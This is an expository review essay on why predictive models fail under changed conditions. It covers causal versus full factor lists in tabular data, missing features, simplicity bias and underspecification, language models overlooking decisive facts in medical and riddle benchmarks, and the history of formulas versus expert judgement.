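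The choice of datasets probably did not favour models that use many factors. TableShift accepted a task only if strong models with all the factors performed worse in the new domain by a statistically significant margin. But its domains are regions, schools, and groups of people or patients, and none of its tasks compares the years before a shock with the years after. Nastl and Hardt also left out the only TableShift task about loans, which concerns the repayment of credit lines secured on a home. They suggest that causal methods might still be useful for predicting deaths from pneumonia caught outside hospital, the problem in which asthma appeared to protect patients.

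### Causes that were not stable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied to the experiment in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They took three tasks in which the causal list had lost by the widest margins: income, public health insurance and voting. Nastl and Hardt had plotted how much each factor's relationship with the outcome changed between domains, and Machlanski and colleagues coloured in the causal factors on those plots. Many of the causal factors had the largest changes, including race and place of birth in the income task, and age and difficulties with sight or thinking in the insurance task. For many factors outside the causal lists, the relationship with the outcome hardly changed.

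True causes should not behave like this when all of them are recorded, so Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or omitted factors were distorting the relationships. Place of birth may well affect income, for instance, but the size of the effect probably depends on the local labour market, which is not in the data. They attribute the full list's good performance to stable factors that the causal list had excluded.

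Machlanski and colleagues complain that nobody checked the factors for stability before putting them on the list. This is a good reason not to treat the experiment as a test of the causal guarantee, but the practical finding still holds. Researchers who read the literature, took medical advice and tried to pick dependable causes often picked unstable factors, and a bank or hospital would probably do no better. Checking for stability requires outcomes from several domains, and a factor that was stable in all of them may still change in the next.

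To show when a causal list does win, they generated artificial data from the equation

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

Here x is the factor they call causal, r is a set of other factors with weights b, and s sets the strength and direction of the relationship between r and the outcome. They trained linear models with s = 1. The model with all the factors predicted better when s was still 1 in the test, but the model with only x predicted better when s was −1, which reversed the relationship.

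The outcome follows from the equation, and a little algebra gives the point at which the advantage changes hands. Suppose that all the factors are independent with variance 1, that the noise also has variance 1, and that B is the sum of the squared weights in b. The full model goes on using b when the right weights are s times b, so its mean squared error is 1 + (1 − s)²B. The short model ignores r, and its error is 1 + s²B. With B = 1, the errors are:

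| Relationship in the test | s | All factors | x only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Half as strong | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Gone | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Reversed | −1 | 5 | 2 |

The extra factors help until their relationship with the outcome has lost half its strength. Similarly, the lender's income weight helped until the link between income and job security had halved. In Nastl and Hardt's own artificial experiments, causal factors also gave the best accuracy in a new domain only after a strong shift.

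This demonstration depends little on the label "causal". Since r appears in the equation that produces y, most readers would call those factors causes too. The experiment shows that leaving out a factor helps when its relationship to y is about to reverse, whether or not the factor is a cause. It cannot show how often real relationships reverse, and in the three real tasks that Machlanski and colleagues examined, many of the non-causal factors were stable.

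### The same lists with other training methods

Reddy and colleagues, whose theory of hidden factors tries to explain why long lists help, ran their own experiments on eight of the same datasets with the same lists. These experiments show how much the result depends on the training method, but they are not independent evidence about which factors are stable. The table gives average percentage accuracy in the new domains.

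| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Plain neural network | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO (trains for the worst-off domain) | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| IRM (seeks one rule that suits every domain) | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
| VREX (penalizes unequal errors between domains) | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

With XGBoost, the most accurate method, moving from the causal list to the arguably causal list adds 6.8 points, and moving to the full list adds another 0.28. The shift gap falls from 11.3 points to 8.1 with the first change, then rises slightly to 8.2 with the second. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from expanding the very strict causal list to the arguably causal one, and a developer who could collect only the factors on that second list would lose very little.

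For three of the five methods, the arguably causal list did better than the full one in the new domains, by about half a point for the neural network and VREX and by 1.2 points for Group DRO. These differences are weak evidence because they are small and each figure averages five random settings of the method, without tuning. Group DRO also did worse in the training domains when it received all the factors, falling from 83.76% to 78.40%. This suggests that it learned poorly from the longer list, rather than that the extra factors became misleading in the new domains. The advantage of using all factors over a good medium-length list seems to depend on whether the method can learn well from all of them.

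The impossible figure that Reddy and colleagues give for the changed relationship in hospital readmission is not a lone slip. Seven of their eight datasets have values between 1.88 and 2.13, above the maximum of one bit, so these figures should not be read as magnitudes. The other columns of the same table allow a check, because the two expansions of I(X;Y) imply that

I(Y;E|X) = I(Y;E) − I(X;E) + I(X;E|Y)

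For hospital readmission, the right-hand side is 0.068 − 0.097 + 0.107 = 0.078, but the printed value is 2.032. Across the eight datasets, the identity gives values from 0.02 to 0.42 and changes their order. Diabetes has the largest printed value but the sixth-largest recalculated one, and the pupils' answers move from last place to second. Any errors in the other three columns would carry over to the recalculated values, so these can't replace the printed ones, but they suggest that even the ranking of the printed values is unreliable.

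Relationships between factors and outcomes often change in tables of records, but these experiments do not establish how much of the lost accuracy those changes cause. TableShift found no clear connection between the size of the accuracy gap and either changed inputs or changed relationships, though an exploratory analysis in the paper pointed towards changed inputs. Reddy and colleagues cite WhyShift, a 2023 study of the question by Liu and colleagues, for the suggestion to collect additional factors that make the relationship steadier between domains. On that view, a new factor is useful if it accounts for differences between places or periods that the existing factors leave unexplained.

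### Factors that disappear after training

None of these experiments tested one risk of using more factors, which is that more of them can go missing later, such as when a sensor breaks or a supplier stops sending data. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) measured how much missing factors hurt performance on 12 datasets, whose subjects included credit, heart disease and electricity. They trained each model on all the factors and then removed some of them at the time of use. They replaced each missing number with that factor's average in the training data, and each missing category with the most common one. For each share of factors removed, they averaged the results over up to 10,000 different combinations of missing factors.

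The table gives results for the four yes-or-no tasks. The ranks are out of 24 models, and the changes are relative, so a loss of 7.6% lowers an accuracy of 80% to about 74%.

| Model | Rank, all factors | Rank, 40% missing | Change, 20% missing | Change, 40% missing | Change, 80% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA | 1 | 24 | −16.1% | −27.1% | −32.9% |
| CatBoost | 2 | 4 | −3.5% | −10.5% | −23.8% |
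| XGBoost | 3 | 23 | −7.6% | −21.8% | −32.8% |
| TabPFN | 7 | 13 | −4.8% | −11.8% | −23.5% |
| SAINT | 8 | 1 | −1.6% | −4.2% | −14.2% |
| TabLLM | 9 | 3 | −2.2% | −4.2% | −6.6% |
| UniPredict | 15 | 2 | −1.9% | −3.8% | −7.4% |
| NODE | 22 | 20 | −0.9% | −3.1% | −10.9% |

ModernNCA, which predicts from similar past cases, was the most accurate model with complete data but the least accurate when 40% of the factors were missing. XGBoost's accuracy fell almost as much. CatBoost, another boosted-tree model, lost much less accuracy, so the drop is not simply a weakness of tree-based models. But in the four tasks that predict a number, the typical error of all three boosted-tree models rose by 23–25% when 20% of the factors were missing.

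A model that loses little performance when factors are missing may still perform poorly. NODE, a neural network built to imitate decision trees, lost little because it was poor to begin with. TabLLM and UniPredict, which are language models adapted to tables, had small losses and ranked high once factors were missing, but they did not lead when the data were complete or nearly complete.

The models lost more accuracy when the missing factors had been more closely correlated with the outcome. The strength of that correlation and the loss of accuracy were correlated at 0.74. Removing a weakly related factor sometimes improved the predictions.

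Cheng and colleagues also trained models on only the factors that remained. These models consistently did better than models that had learned from the full list and then lost part of it. The invented lender shows why. Suppose it has learned the correct weights for income and job security when the job-security column fails, and the system fills in the average, which is zero. The lender now predicts from income alone, still using a weight of 2, which was correct only in combination with job security. Its error is 12.25, compared with 10 for a lender that never recorded job security and learned a weight of 3.5 for income.

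Apart from the missing columns, the test data in these experiments came from the same source as the training data, so the experiments do not test a move to a new domain. Real outages may do more harm, because a broken feed can deliver a plausible wrong number instead of an average, and nobody may notice. The experiments still limit the case for using many factors. Extra factors help as long as their data keep arriving, and a system that relies heavily on a few strong factors needs another model ready in case those data stop.

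### Models pretrained on many tables

By 2026, tabular foundation models posed the strongest challenge to boosted trees. Developers pretrain these models on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. The user then supplies labelled rows from a new table along with the cases to predict, and the model makes its predictions without updating its weights. A model trained on thousands of tables might conceivably have learned which kinds of relationship tend to last.

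The broadest test so far is *Beyond IID* (2026), which compares three foundation models with eight conventional ones on 142 datasets. The test cases were sometimes a random sample, sometimes later than the training cases, and sometimes from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country. On about 70% of the datasets, at least one foundation model beat or matched every conventional model. The foundation models did best on small tables with random test cases.

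The foundation models did worse on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and on unseen groups. Only these two properties significantly predicted a poor rank once the analysis took the others into account. The models also seemed to struggle when test cases came later than the training data, but mainly because those datasets tended to be large. The failure on unseen groups is the relevant one here because a lender opening in a new state faces a similar situation. Several members of the team develop these models, and some work for a company that builds them, so they had little to gain from reporting this failure.

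The comparison ranks models and varies the list of factors in only one small way. Where each row of a grouped table had its own outcome, the researchers removed the column that identifies the group, to stop models from memorizing it. A hospital's number, for example, does not help a model make predictions for a hospital that was not in the data. Removing the column gave the better average rank 71% of the time, though one foundation model, TabPFN-2.6, did substantially better without the special treatment of grouped data.

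*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests nine of these models on three TableShift datasets, which cover home-equity loans, lead in children's blood, and voting. It includes the loan task missing from Nastl and Hardt's study, but three datasets give only limited support for general conclusions about new domains.

### Choosing a list with a few new cases

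All the comparisons of causal and full lists assume that the developer has no outcomes from the new domain. But a lender soon has some after entering a new market. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) ask whether a small number of these outcomes is enough to choose the right list.

In the paper's example, a clinic has plenty of records from one population and wants to predict skin cancer in another with different skin tones. It knows two causes and two kinds of symptom. One kind of symptom looks different on different skin, so the clinic drops it. It doesn't know whether the other kind also differs between the populations. Including that symptom improves predictions if it is the same in both, but using the causes alone is safer if it differs. The clinic can't settle this with more of its old records,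 because they don't cover the new population.

The clinic can train one model for each candidate list on the old records and compare them on the new cases. Kostin and colleagues prove, for linear models, how many cases this takes. The margin is the difference in error, in the new domain, between the best candidate and another. With enough old data and a limited change in the inputs, their procedure can find the best candidate if every margin is larger than roughly

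log(number of candidates) / (number of new labelled cases)

If the margins are smaller than that, no method can reliably do it. With 8 candidate lists and 200 new cases, the threshold is about 0.01, ignoring constants. Picking the list with the lowest error on the new cases may need a margin on the order of the square root of that, about 0.1. The procedure improves on this by blending the candidates, discarding those that differ too much from the blend, and repeating. It also fits a model to the new cases alone and falls back on it when none of the candidates comes close, which limits the harm if information from the old domain is misleading.

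Large changes in the domain produce large margins between lists, which makes the right list easier to recognize when the choice matters most. When the margin is tiny, a wrong choice does little harm. Kostin and colleagues acknowledge that stable lists often perform worse than ordinary training on realistic data, either because nobody can identify the stable factors or because those factors predict too weakly. They always keep the full list among the candidates.

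## Experiments in which a model is given the decisive fact and ignores it

A factor in the data helps only if the model uses it. The lender's question about payment holidays had zero weight because none of the old loans had a yes answer. But a model can also ignore a factor that varied widely in its training data and predicted the outcome well. In models trained on tables or images, this can happen when another factor fits the old data just as well. Language models can ignore a sentence that contradicts a familiar story.

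### Why training favours the easiest factor

A training program starts with weights that are zero or random and corrects them in many small steps. For a model that adds up weighted factors, each step changes the weight on a factor X by

change in weight = step size × average of (Y − Ŷ)X

where Y is the outcome and Ŷ is the model's prediction. The gap Y − Ŷ appears in the update for every factor. Once one factor has closed the gap, the others stop gaining weight, however informative they are.

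Suppose the lender has two columns that show whether an applicant's employer is still trading, one from the company register and one based on salary deposits. Y is +1 for repayment and −1 for default, and in the old data both columns always have the same sign as Y. The register column is +3 or −3, and the salary column is +1 or −1. Both weights start at zero, and the register's weight grows three times as fast because its values are three times as large. When training stops, the register's weight is 0.3 and the salary column's is 0.1, so the register supplies nine tenths of every prediction.

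If the register's entries later become unrelated to repayment, the lender's decisions still follow them and are right only half the time. The salary column still gives the correct answer for every applicant, but its weight is too small to change a decision. If the salary column becomes unrelated to repayment instead, every decision stays right.

Putting both columns on the same scale would fix this example. Neural networks also tend to learn the simplest relationship that fits the data and neglect more complicated ones. Rescaling doesn't remove this tendency, called simplicity bias, because it depends on the shape of the relationship between a factor and the outcome.

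*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) measured how strongly networks can favor simple factors over complex ones. In one artificial dataset, a single cutoff on one factor separated the two classes. Each of several other factors also separated them, but only when its values were divided into five bands that alternated between the classes. The researchers trained three types of network and then scrambled some of the factors in the test cases. When they scrambled the simple factor, the AUC fell to 0.5, no better than guessing. When they scrambled all the banded factors and left the simple one alone, the AUC stayed at 1.0. The networks had learned nothing usable from the banded factors, and adding more of them did not help. The same thing happened when the simplest factor had five bands and the others had seven, so the bias depends on how simple a factor is compared with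 the others.

These datasets are an extreme case because one factor predicts the outcome perfectly, leaving no error for the others to reduce. Real datasets seldom contain such a factor. When the strongest factor leaves some error, a model can still learn to give weight to a second factor that adds information the first lacks, which is consistent with the success of long lists of factors in Nastl and Hardt's experiments.

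In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias relied on partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supplied a definition and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much smaller than the networks in common use. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that the bias can make a model perform worse on one group of cases solely because that group is harder to learn than another, even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious misleading factor.

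A preference for simple relationships is often useful, because a complicated rule may fit the old data only by accident. The preference does harm when the simple factor is a shortcut, a factor that gives the right answer in training but not under the conditions where the model will be used. A history of asthma was such a shortcut in the pneumonia records.

### Equally accurate models that rely on different factors

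Sometimes two factors are equally easy to learn, and chance determines which one the model relies on. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of problem underspecification. Many models fit the training data and pass the usual test equally well, and nothing in the procedure specifies which one the program should return.

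For example, suppose the lender's two columns now both hold +1 or −1. Each training step then changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays what it was at the random start. One run starts with weights of 0.4 for the register and −0.2 for the salary column, and ends at 0.8 and 0.2. A second run, with the starting weights swapped, ends at 0.2 and 0.8.

Both models predict perfectly on the old loans, including any that the lender held back for testing, because the two columns agree on all of them. The lender therefore could not have known from testing which model it had. When the register's entries become unrelated to repayment, the first model is right half the time and the second is right every time.

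Retraining the model from another random start would have revealed the problem, because the two runs produce different results for any applicant whose columns conflict. This check works less well against simplicity bias, which pushes every run towards the same factor.

Real models with similar accuracy can also differ in this way. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, CatBoost and XGBoost ranked next to each other with complete data, but XGBoost lost about twice as much accuracy when 40% of the factors were missing. The random start does not explain this gap, because CatBoost and XGBoost are different training methods.

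### How a language model can miss a fact in its text

A lender that uses a language model could paste in an applicant's whole letter, so no fact in it would be left out for lack of a column. But the model may still give a fact too little weight. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* illustrates this with a patient who has known epilepsy and collapses. The heart tracing shows complete heart block, which would explain the collapse, but the model sticks with the first fact it was given, the epilepsy, and answers that the patient had a seizure.

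Researchers have to measure the weight a model gives a sentence because, unlike the lender's 15 points for a missed payment, it can't be looked up. They give the model two versions of a case that differ in one fact and compare the answers. The answer should change if the fact is decisive and stay the same if it is irrelevant.

*Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025), by Soffer, Sorin and colleagues, changed decisive facts in well-known puzzles and medical-ethics cases, according to a release from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where two of them work. In the original version of one puzzle, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's own son. The surgeon is the boy's mother, which many people miss because they picture a man.

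In the altered version of the surgeon riddle, the text states that the boy's father is the surgeon, but some models still answered that the surgeon must be the mother. In the usual version of another case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. The researchers rewrote it so that the parents had already agreed to the transfusion, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

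The cause is probably similar to that in the lender's payment holiday example. In the text that language models learn from, the surgeon nearly always turns out to be the mother, so the rest of the story predicts the ending almost perfectly. A sentence like the one that now determines the answer rarely changed the ending in that text. The examples show that commercial models can fail this way, but not how often, because Mount Sinai's release gave no error rates.

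### Medical questions with an unusual fact

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) counts such failures using mARC-QA, a test of 100 multiple-choice questions, each written so that a familiar medical pattern leads to the wrong answer. Psychologists call the human version of this error the *Einstellung* effect, in which experience with one method of solving a problem stops a person from seeing a better one.

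The questions use three kinds of trap, sometimes in combination:

- A familiar clue appears with a fact that rules out the familiar conclusion.
- The usual diagnosis or treatment looks tempting, but the doctor needs more information before acting.
- A laboratory value crosses the usual limit, but the patient's circumstances mean that the usual limit doesn't apply.

One question described a lethargic patient who had no brain and was taking a drug that prevents blood clots. Lethargy in a patient on such a drug normally raises concern about bleeding in the brain. GPT-4o reasoned that the patient's abnormal recording of brain activity might point to a bleed, although a patient without a brain can have neither a normal recording nor a brain bleed. The right answer was to ask for more of the patient's history. Another question involved a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1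 suggested measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

Five doctors averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. Most of the others scored below 50%, some no better than chance. Each model answered every question 15 times, with the patient's age changed by a few days. The best models often repeated the same wrong answer, so a user who took consistency as a sign of confidence would have trusted them too much.

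Kim and colleagues wanted questions that a new medical graduate could answer, so that a wrong answer would suggest inflexible thinking rather than missing knowledge. Three doctors voted on whether each question was reasonable. But the doctors who took the test were wrong about a third of the time, and on 20 of the questions most of them were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 reliably answered nine of those 20 correctly. On those nine, the model seems to have followed the unusual fact when most of the doctors did not.

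The test also has no ordinary version of each question. To show that the absent brain caused GPT-4o's error, GPT-4o would have to answer the same question correctly for a normal patient. Some of the errors may instead have come from confusion about the format or from the option to seek more information, which 53 of the questions offered. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally shown that the questions measure the *Einstellung* effect. They also acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to see such cases in practice.

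### Pairs of cases that differ in the decisive evidence

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *MedEinst*, using 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. They used a language model to turn structured patient cases from a public collection into first-person accounts. To make the second case in each pair, they replaced only the evidence that distinguished the correct diagnosis from its closest rival, so that the rival became correct.

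A pair entered the test only if at least two of three language-model judges agreed that the new evidence pointed to the new diagnosis. Four doctors also reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and found 96.1% of them valid.

The table shows how often six of the models diagnosed the original case correctly, and how they handled the altered versions of the cases they had solved. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two outcomes. All figures are percentages.

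| Model | Original correct | After the change: new diagnosis (correct) | After the change: old diagnosis | After the change: something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 29 | 52 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 20 | 61 | 19 |
| Kimi K2 | 48 | 26 | 47 | 27 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45 | 16 | 66 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42 | 27 | 46 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 29 | 43 | 28 |

Chen and colleagues focus on the bias trap rate, which is how often a model repeats the old diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a clearly lower rate than GPT-5, but only because more of its wrong answers were other diseases. Both models found the new diagnosis in 29% of the cases they had originally solved. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were equally accurate on the original cases, but GPT-5 did noticeably better on the altered ones. As with underspecification, accuracy on ordinary cases did not reveal this difference.

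The trap rates should also be compared with chance. Chen and colleagues chose hard cases in which the probabilities of the correct diagnosis and its closest rival differed by less than 0.5%. A model that picked randomly between the two would solve half of the original cases and then repeat the old diagnosis in half of the altered ones. A trap rate of 52% therefore does not prove that a model is fixated on its first diagnosis.

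All three models still seemed to favour the old diagnosis, which the evidence no longer supported. Among the answers that named one of the two diseases, GPT-5 chose the old one 64% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 59%. Random guessing would give 50%, and a model that used the new evidence should choose the old diagnosis much less often than that.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were also the three judges. On average, at least two thirds of their votes must have confirmed that the new evidence supported the new diagnosis. Yet when they had to make the diagnosis themselves, they found it in fewer than a third of the cases they had solved before. Checking a suggested diagnosis is easier than finding one, but the contrast still suggests that the models often had the necessary knowledge and did not apply it. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) reached a similar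 conclusion from four other clinical tasks, in which models repeatedly failed to reason from the context despite having the relevant background knowledge.

A model can acknowledge a decisive fact and still fail to apply it. Chen and colleagues sorted GPT-5's errors and found that in a little over 35% of them the model never acknowledged the key symptoms. In the rest, it acknowledged them but either analysed them too little or explained them away in favour of its first diagnosis. A doctor who sees the decisive symptom mentioned in the model's reasoning therefore can't assume that it affected the answer.

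Chen and colleagues' figures give mixed support to their further claim that larger models are more prone to the problem because they have absorbed the usual patterns more thoroughly. Among the Qwen3 models, the trap rate fell from 54% at 14 billion parameters to 43% at 32 billion and stayed there at 235 billion. For the medical model Lingshu, it rose from 37% in the small version to 54% in the large one, but the small version solved only 15% of the original cases. The doctors in the study checked the cases but did not diagnose them, so there is no human score for comparison.

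### Details that should make no difference

A model can also give weight to irrelevant details. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, rewrote patients' messages in nine ways without changing the medical facts. They added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, put everything in capitals or lower case, made the language more dramatic or more hesitant, and swapped or removed references to the patient's gender. They excluded conditions for which gender matters medically, such as ovarian cancer.

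The messages came from two collections, one of cancer patients' questions with summaries written by GPT-4 and one of health questions from Reddit. After filtering, the collections had 61 and 147 cases, although the paper also gives a total of 225. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each message three times. The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

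Language models give varying answers to the same message, so Gourabathina and colleagues asked the original questions again and subtracted that natural variation. The table shows the remaining effect on advice to manage at home, in percentage points averaged over the four models. An error is advice to manage at home when a clinician's answer called for more care.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Changed to managing at home in error |
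|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Suggestions to manage at home rose by about 4.6 points on average, less than the 7 to 9 percent increase reported in MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. The 7 to 9 percent figure is how often the advice changed in either direction. For typos, the rise in suggestions to manage at home was too small to distinguish from zero.

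Overall accuracy on these treatment questions did not change, so other errors must have become rarer as wrongful advice to stay at home became more common. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this change, even though staying at home with a serious illness usually does more harm than making an unnecessary visit. The effects also differed by gender. With extra spaces in the message, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

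A separate test of diagnosis used 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams. Accuracy fell by about 7% on average when the researchers changed the wording. The drop was 7.5% when the model read the whole case at once and 7.6% in a conversation of several turns, so conversation seems to have added almost nothing, although Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that it makes the problem worse. The difference between the two tasks was larger, since accuracy fell overall for diagnosis but not for treatment advice.

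Some of the measured effect may come from the method. Llama-3-8B wrote the dramatic, hesitant and gender-altered versions, and it may have changed more than the researchers intended. A simple program made the versions with extra spaces and lower case, and those changes also affected the advice. But Llama-3-8B also sorted the answers to every version into categories, so its mistakes could have influenced all the results. The researchers checked its work on both tasks by hand. According to MIT News, Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher, said follow-up work found that the changes that affected the models did not affect clinicians.

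Answers about moral choices can be just as sensitive to presentation. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* used scenarios in which a driverless car must choose whom to spare. Slight changes to the labels on the options changed the conclusions one would draw about a model's moral preferences, even though the people at risk were the same. For Llama 2 7B, a small model, this was partly because it did not consistently follow the instructions.

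Chen and colleagues changed only decisive evidence, while Gourabathina and colleagues changed only irrelevant wording and used different models. Neither experiment can therefore show whether a model tells the two kinds of detail apart, which a doctor would want to know. A model that never changes its answer would pass every test with irrelevant details and fail every test with decisive ones, and a model that reacts to every change would do the opposite.

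### Results with newer models

Language models improve quickly, so a score from 2024 is weak evidence about a model released two years later. Kim and colleagues found that newer and larger models generally did better on their questions, which suggests the weakness can shrink. The best of those models still scored 14 points below the doctors.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) shows that this failure persisted, using the idea of the altered surgeon puzzle on a larger scale. It compares riddles that need a clever reinterpretation with versions in the same style that have the trick removed, so that the plain reading gives the answer. Nine models looked for a clever reinterpretation in 82.7% of trials with real riddles and in 49.7% of trials with the plain versions. All nine were less accurate on the plain versions, which should have been easier.

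The drop from 82.7% to 49.7% means that the models responded partly to the change. Their errors may arise because they recognize a riddle and look for tricks, or because they remember the original riddle and repeat its solution. The researchers found signs of memorization, since the models did best on riddles that were probably in their training data.

*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) tested three leading models on 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which a solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated sentences. When the researchers removed or altered some of the examples, the models still gave some answers that nobody could have derived from the remaining ones. The models may have memorized the published solutions or filled the gaps with patterns from widely used languages, but the experiment didn't separate these causes. It also didn't test whether more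 reasoning time would help.

*Beyond Memorization* (2026) puts logic puzzles with the same structure into three classic stories, which models have probably seen, and four new ones, such as a safety inspection and a singing contest. This could separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty, because if a model solves the classic version and fails the new one, the difficulty of the logic cannot explain the failure.

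Riddles and language puzzles are very different from the decisions a bank or hospital makes. The closest 2026 evidence on consequential choices is *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, which found language models more brittle on safety scenarios than on commonsense questions. In medicine, the results of Chen and colleagues come from models released in 2025, and those of Kim and colleagues from models available by about the end of 2024. The figures on typos and spacing come from even older models (GPT-4, Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med). *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) also concerns wording, but it examines how patients frame their questions, so a good score there would not show that a current model no longer reacts to a few extra spaces.

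## Research on short formulas, elaborate models and human judges

A lender that distrusts its scoring model might let an experienced loan officer make the final decision, hoping the officer will notice what the model leaves out. For almost a century, psychologists and sociologists have compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas and checked both against actual outcomes, mostly for prisoners, patients and students rather than borrowers. The formulas were usually at least as accurate, often with fewer facts than the experts had. The experts seem to have gained little from the extra facts, unlike the machine-learning models in Nastl and Hardt's experiments, which benefited from extra factors.

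### Experts against formulas

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the parole board of Illinois to predict which prisoners would reoffend after release. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes his method. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. He scored each factor 0 or 1 and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

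Burgess then compared his sum with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, one was right 85% of the time and the other 80%. When they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time. Burgess's sum could be used to predict success for every man with at least ten favourable factors and violation for the rest. Those predictions were right 86% of the time for successes and 51% for violations. This equalled or just beat the better psychiatrist for both kinds of prediction, even though only the psychiatrists had the option of answering "uncertain".

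Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, collected studies comparing experts with formulas in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He called a prediction clinical if a person weighs the facts in their head, and statistical if an equation or table combines them. Meehl wanted both methods to use the same data, and he wanted safeguards, such as testing on new cases, against formulas that fit old cases by accident. Katsikopoulos, Pachur and colleagues count 20 studies in his review (*From Meehl to Fast and Frugal Heuristics (and Back)*, 2008). The experts usually did worse than the formulas, whatever their experience or theoretical school.

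The best-known later count is a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies by Grove and colleagues. According to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, 47% of the studies favoured the formula and 6% favoured the expert, with no real difference in the rest. More training or information did not bring experts closer to the formulas. Experts fell further behind when they had interviewed the person, and did relatively better when they had medical data. Recht reports that a smaller meta-analysis from 2006 covered 48 predictions, of which 52% favoured the formula and 10% the expert.

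These counts overstate what a formula can do by itself. In many of the studies that Meehl reviewed, someone had already picked out the useful factors for the formula, while the experts had to find them in a much larger file. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, then incurable, the formula relied on useful information that pathologists had recorded but combined badly themselves. They examined biopsies from 193 patients, scored each one on nine features and rated the overall severity of the disease. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, report that the overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine scores predicted survival modestly well.

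Recht argues that formulas beat human judges almost by definition when researchers score both on averages. Suppose 100 applicants look identical in the lender's data and 20 of them will default. Predicting a 20% risk for each gives an average squared error of 0.16, the lowest possible with a single prediction for the whole group. If a loan officer instead predicts a 0% risk for half of them and 40% for the other half, based on signs unrelated to default, the average squared error rises to 0.20.

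The argument holds only if the old default rate still applies and the officer knows nothing useful that is missing from the data. A change of context can make either condition false. Most of the studies in these counts did not test such a change, so the formulas' record mainly reflects performance under familiar conditions.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Burgess gave all his factors the same weight. Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that such crude weights are often good enough, and sometimes better than weights fitted to data. Equal weighting means putting every factor on the same scale, reversing any whose higher values point to a worse outcome, and adding them up. Without the common scale, a factor measured in hundreds would far outweigh one measured in single digits.

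The table shows four of Dawes's comparisons. The numbers are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The last column shows the results for fitted weights on cases that were not used to set them.

| Outcome to predict | Cases and factors | Human judges | Formula imitating the judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
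| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 factors | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 90 students, 10 factors | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 90 students, 10 factors | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers at Oregon | 111 students, 3 factors | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

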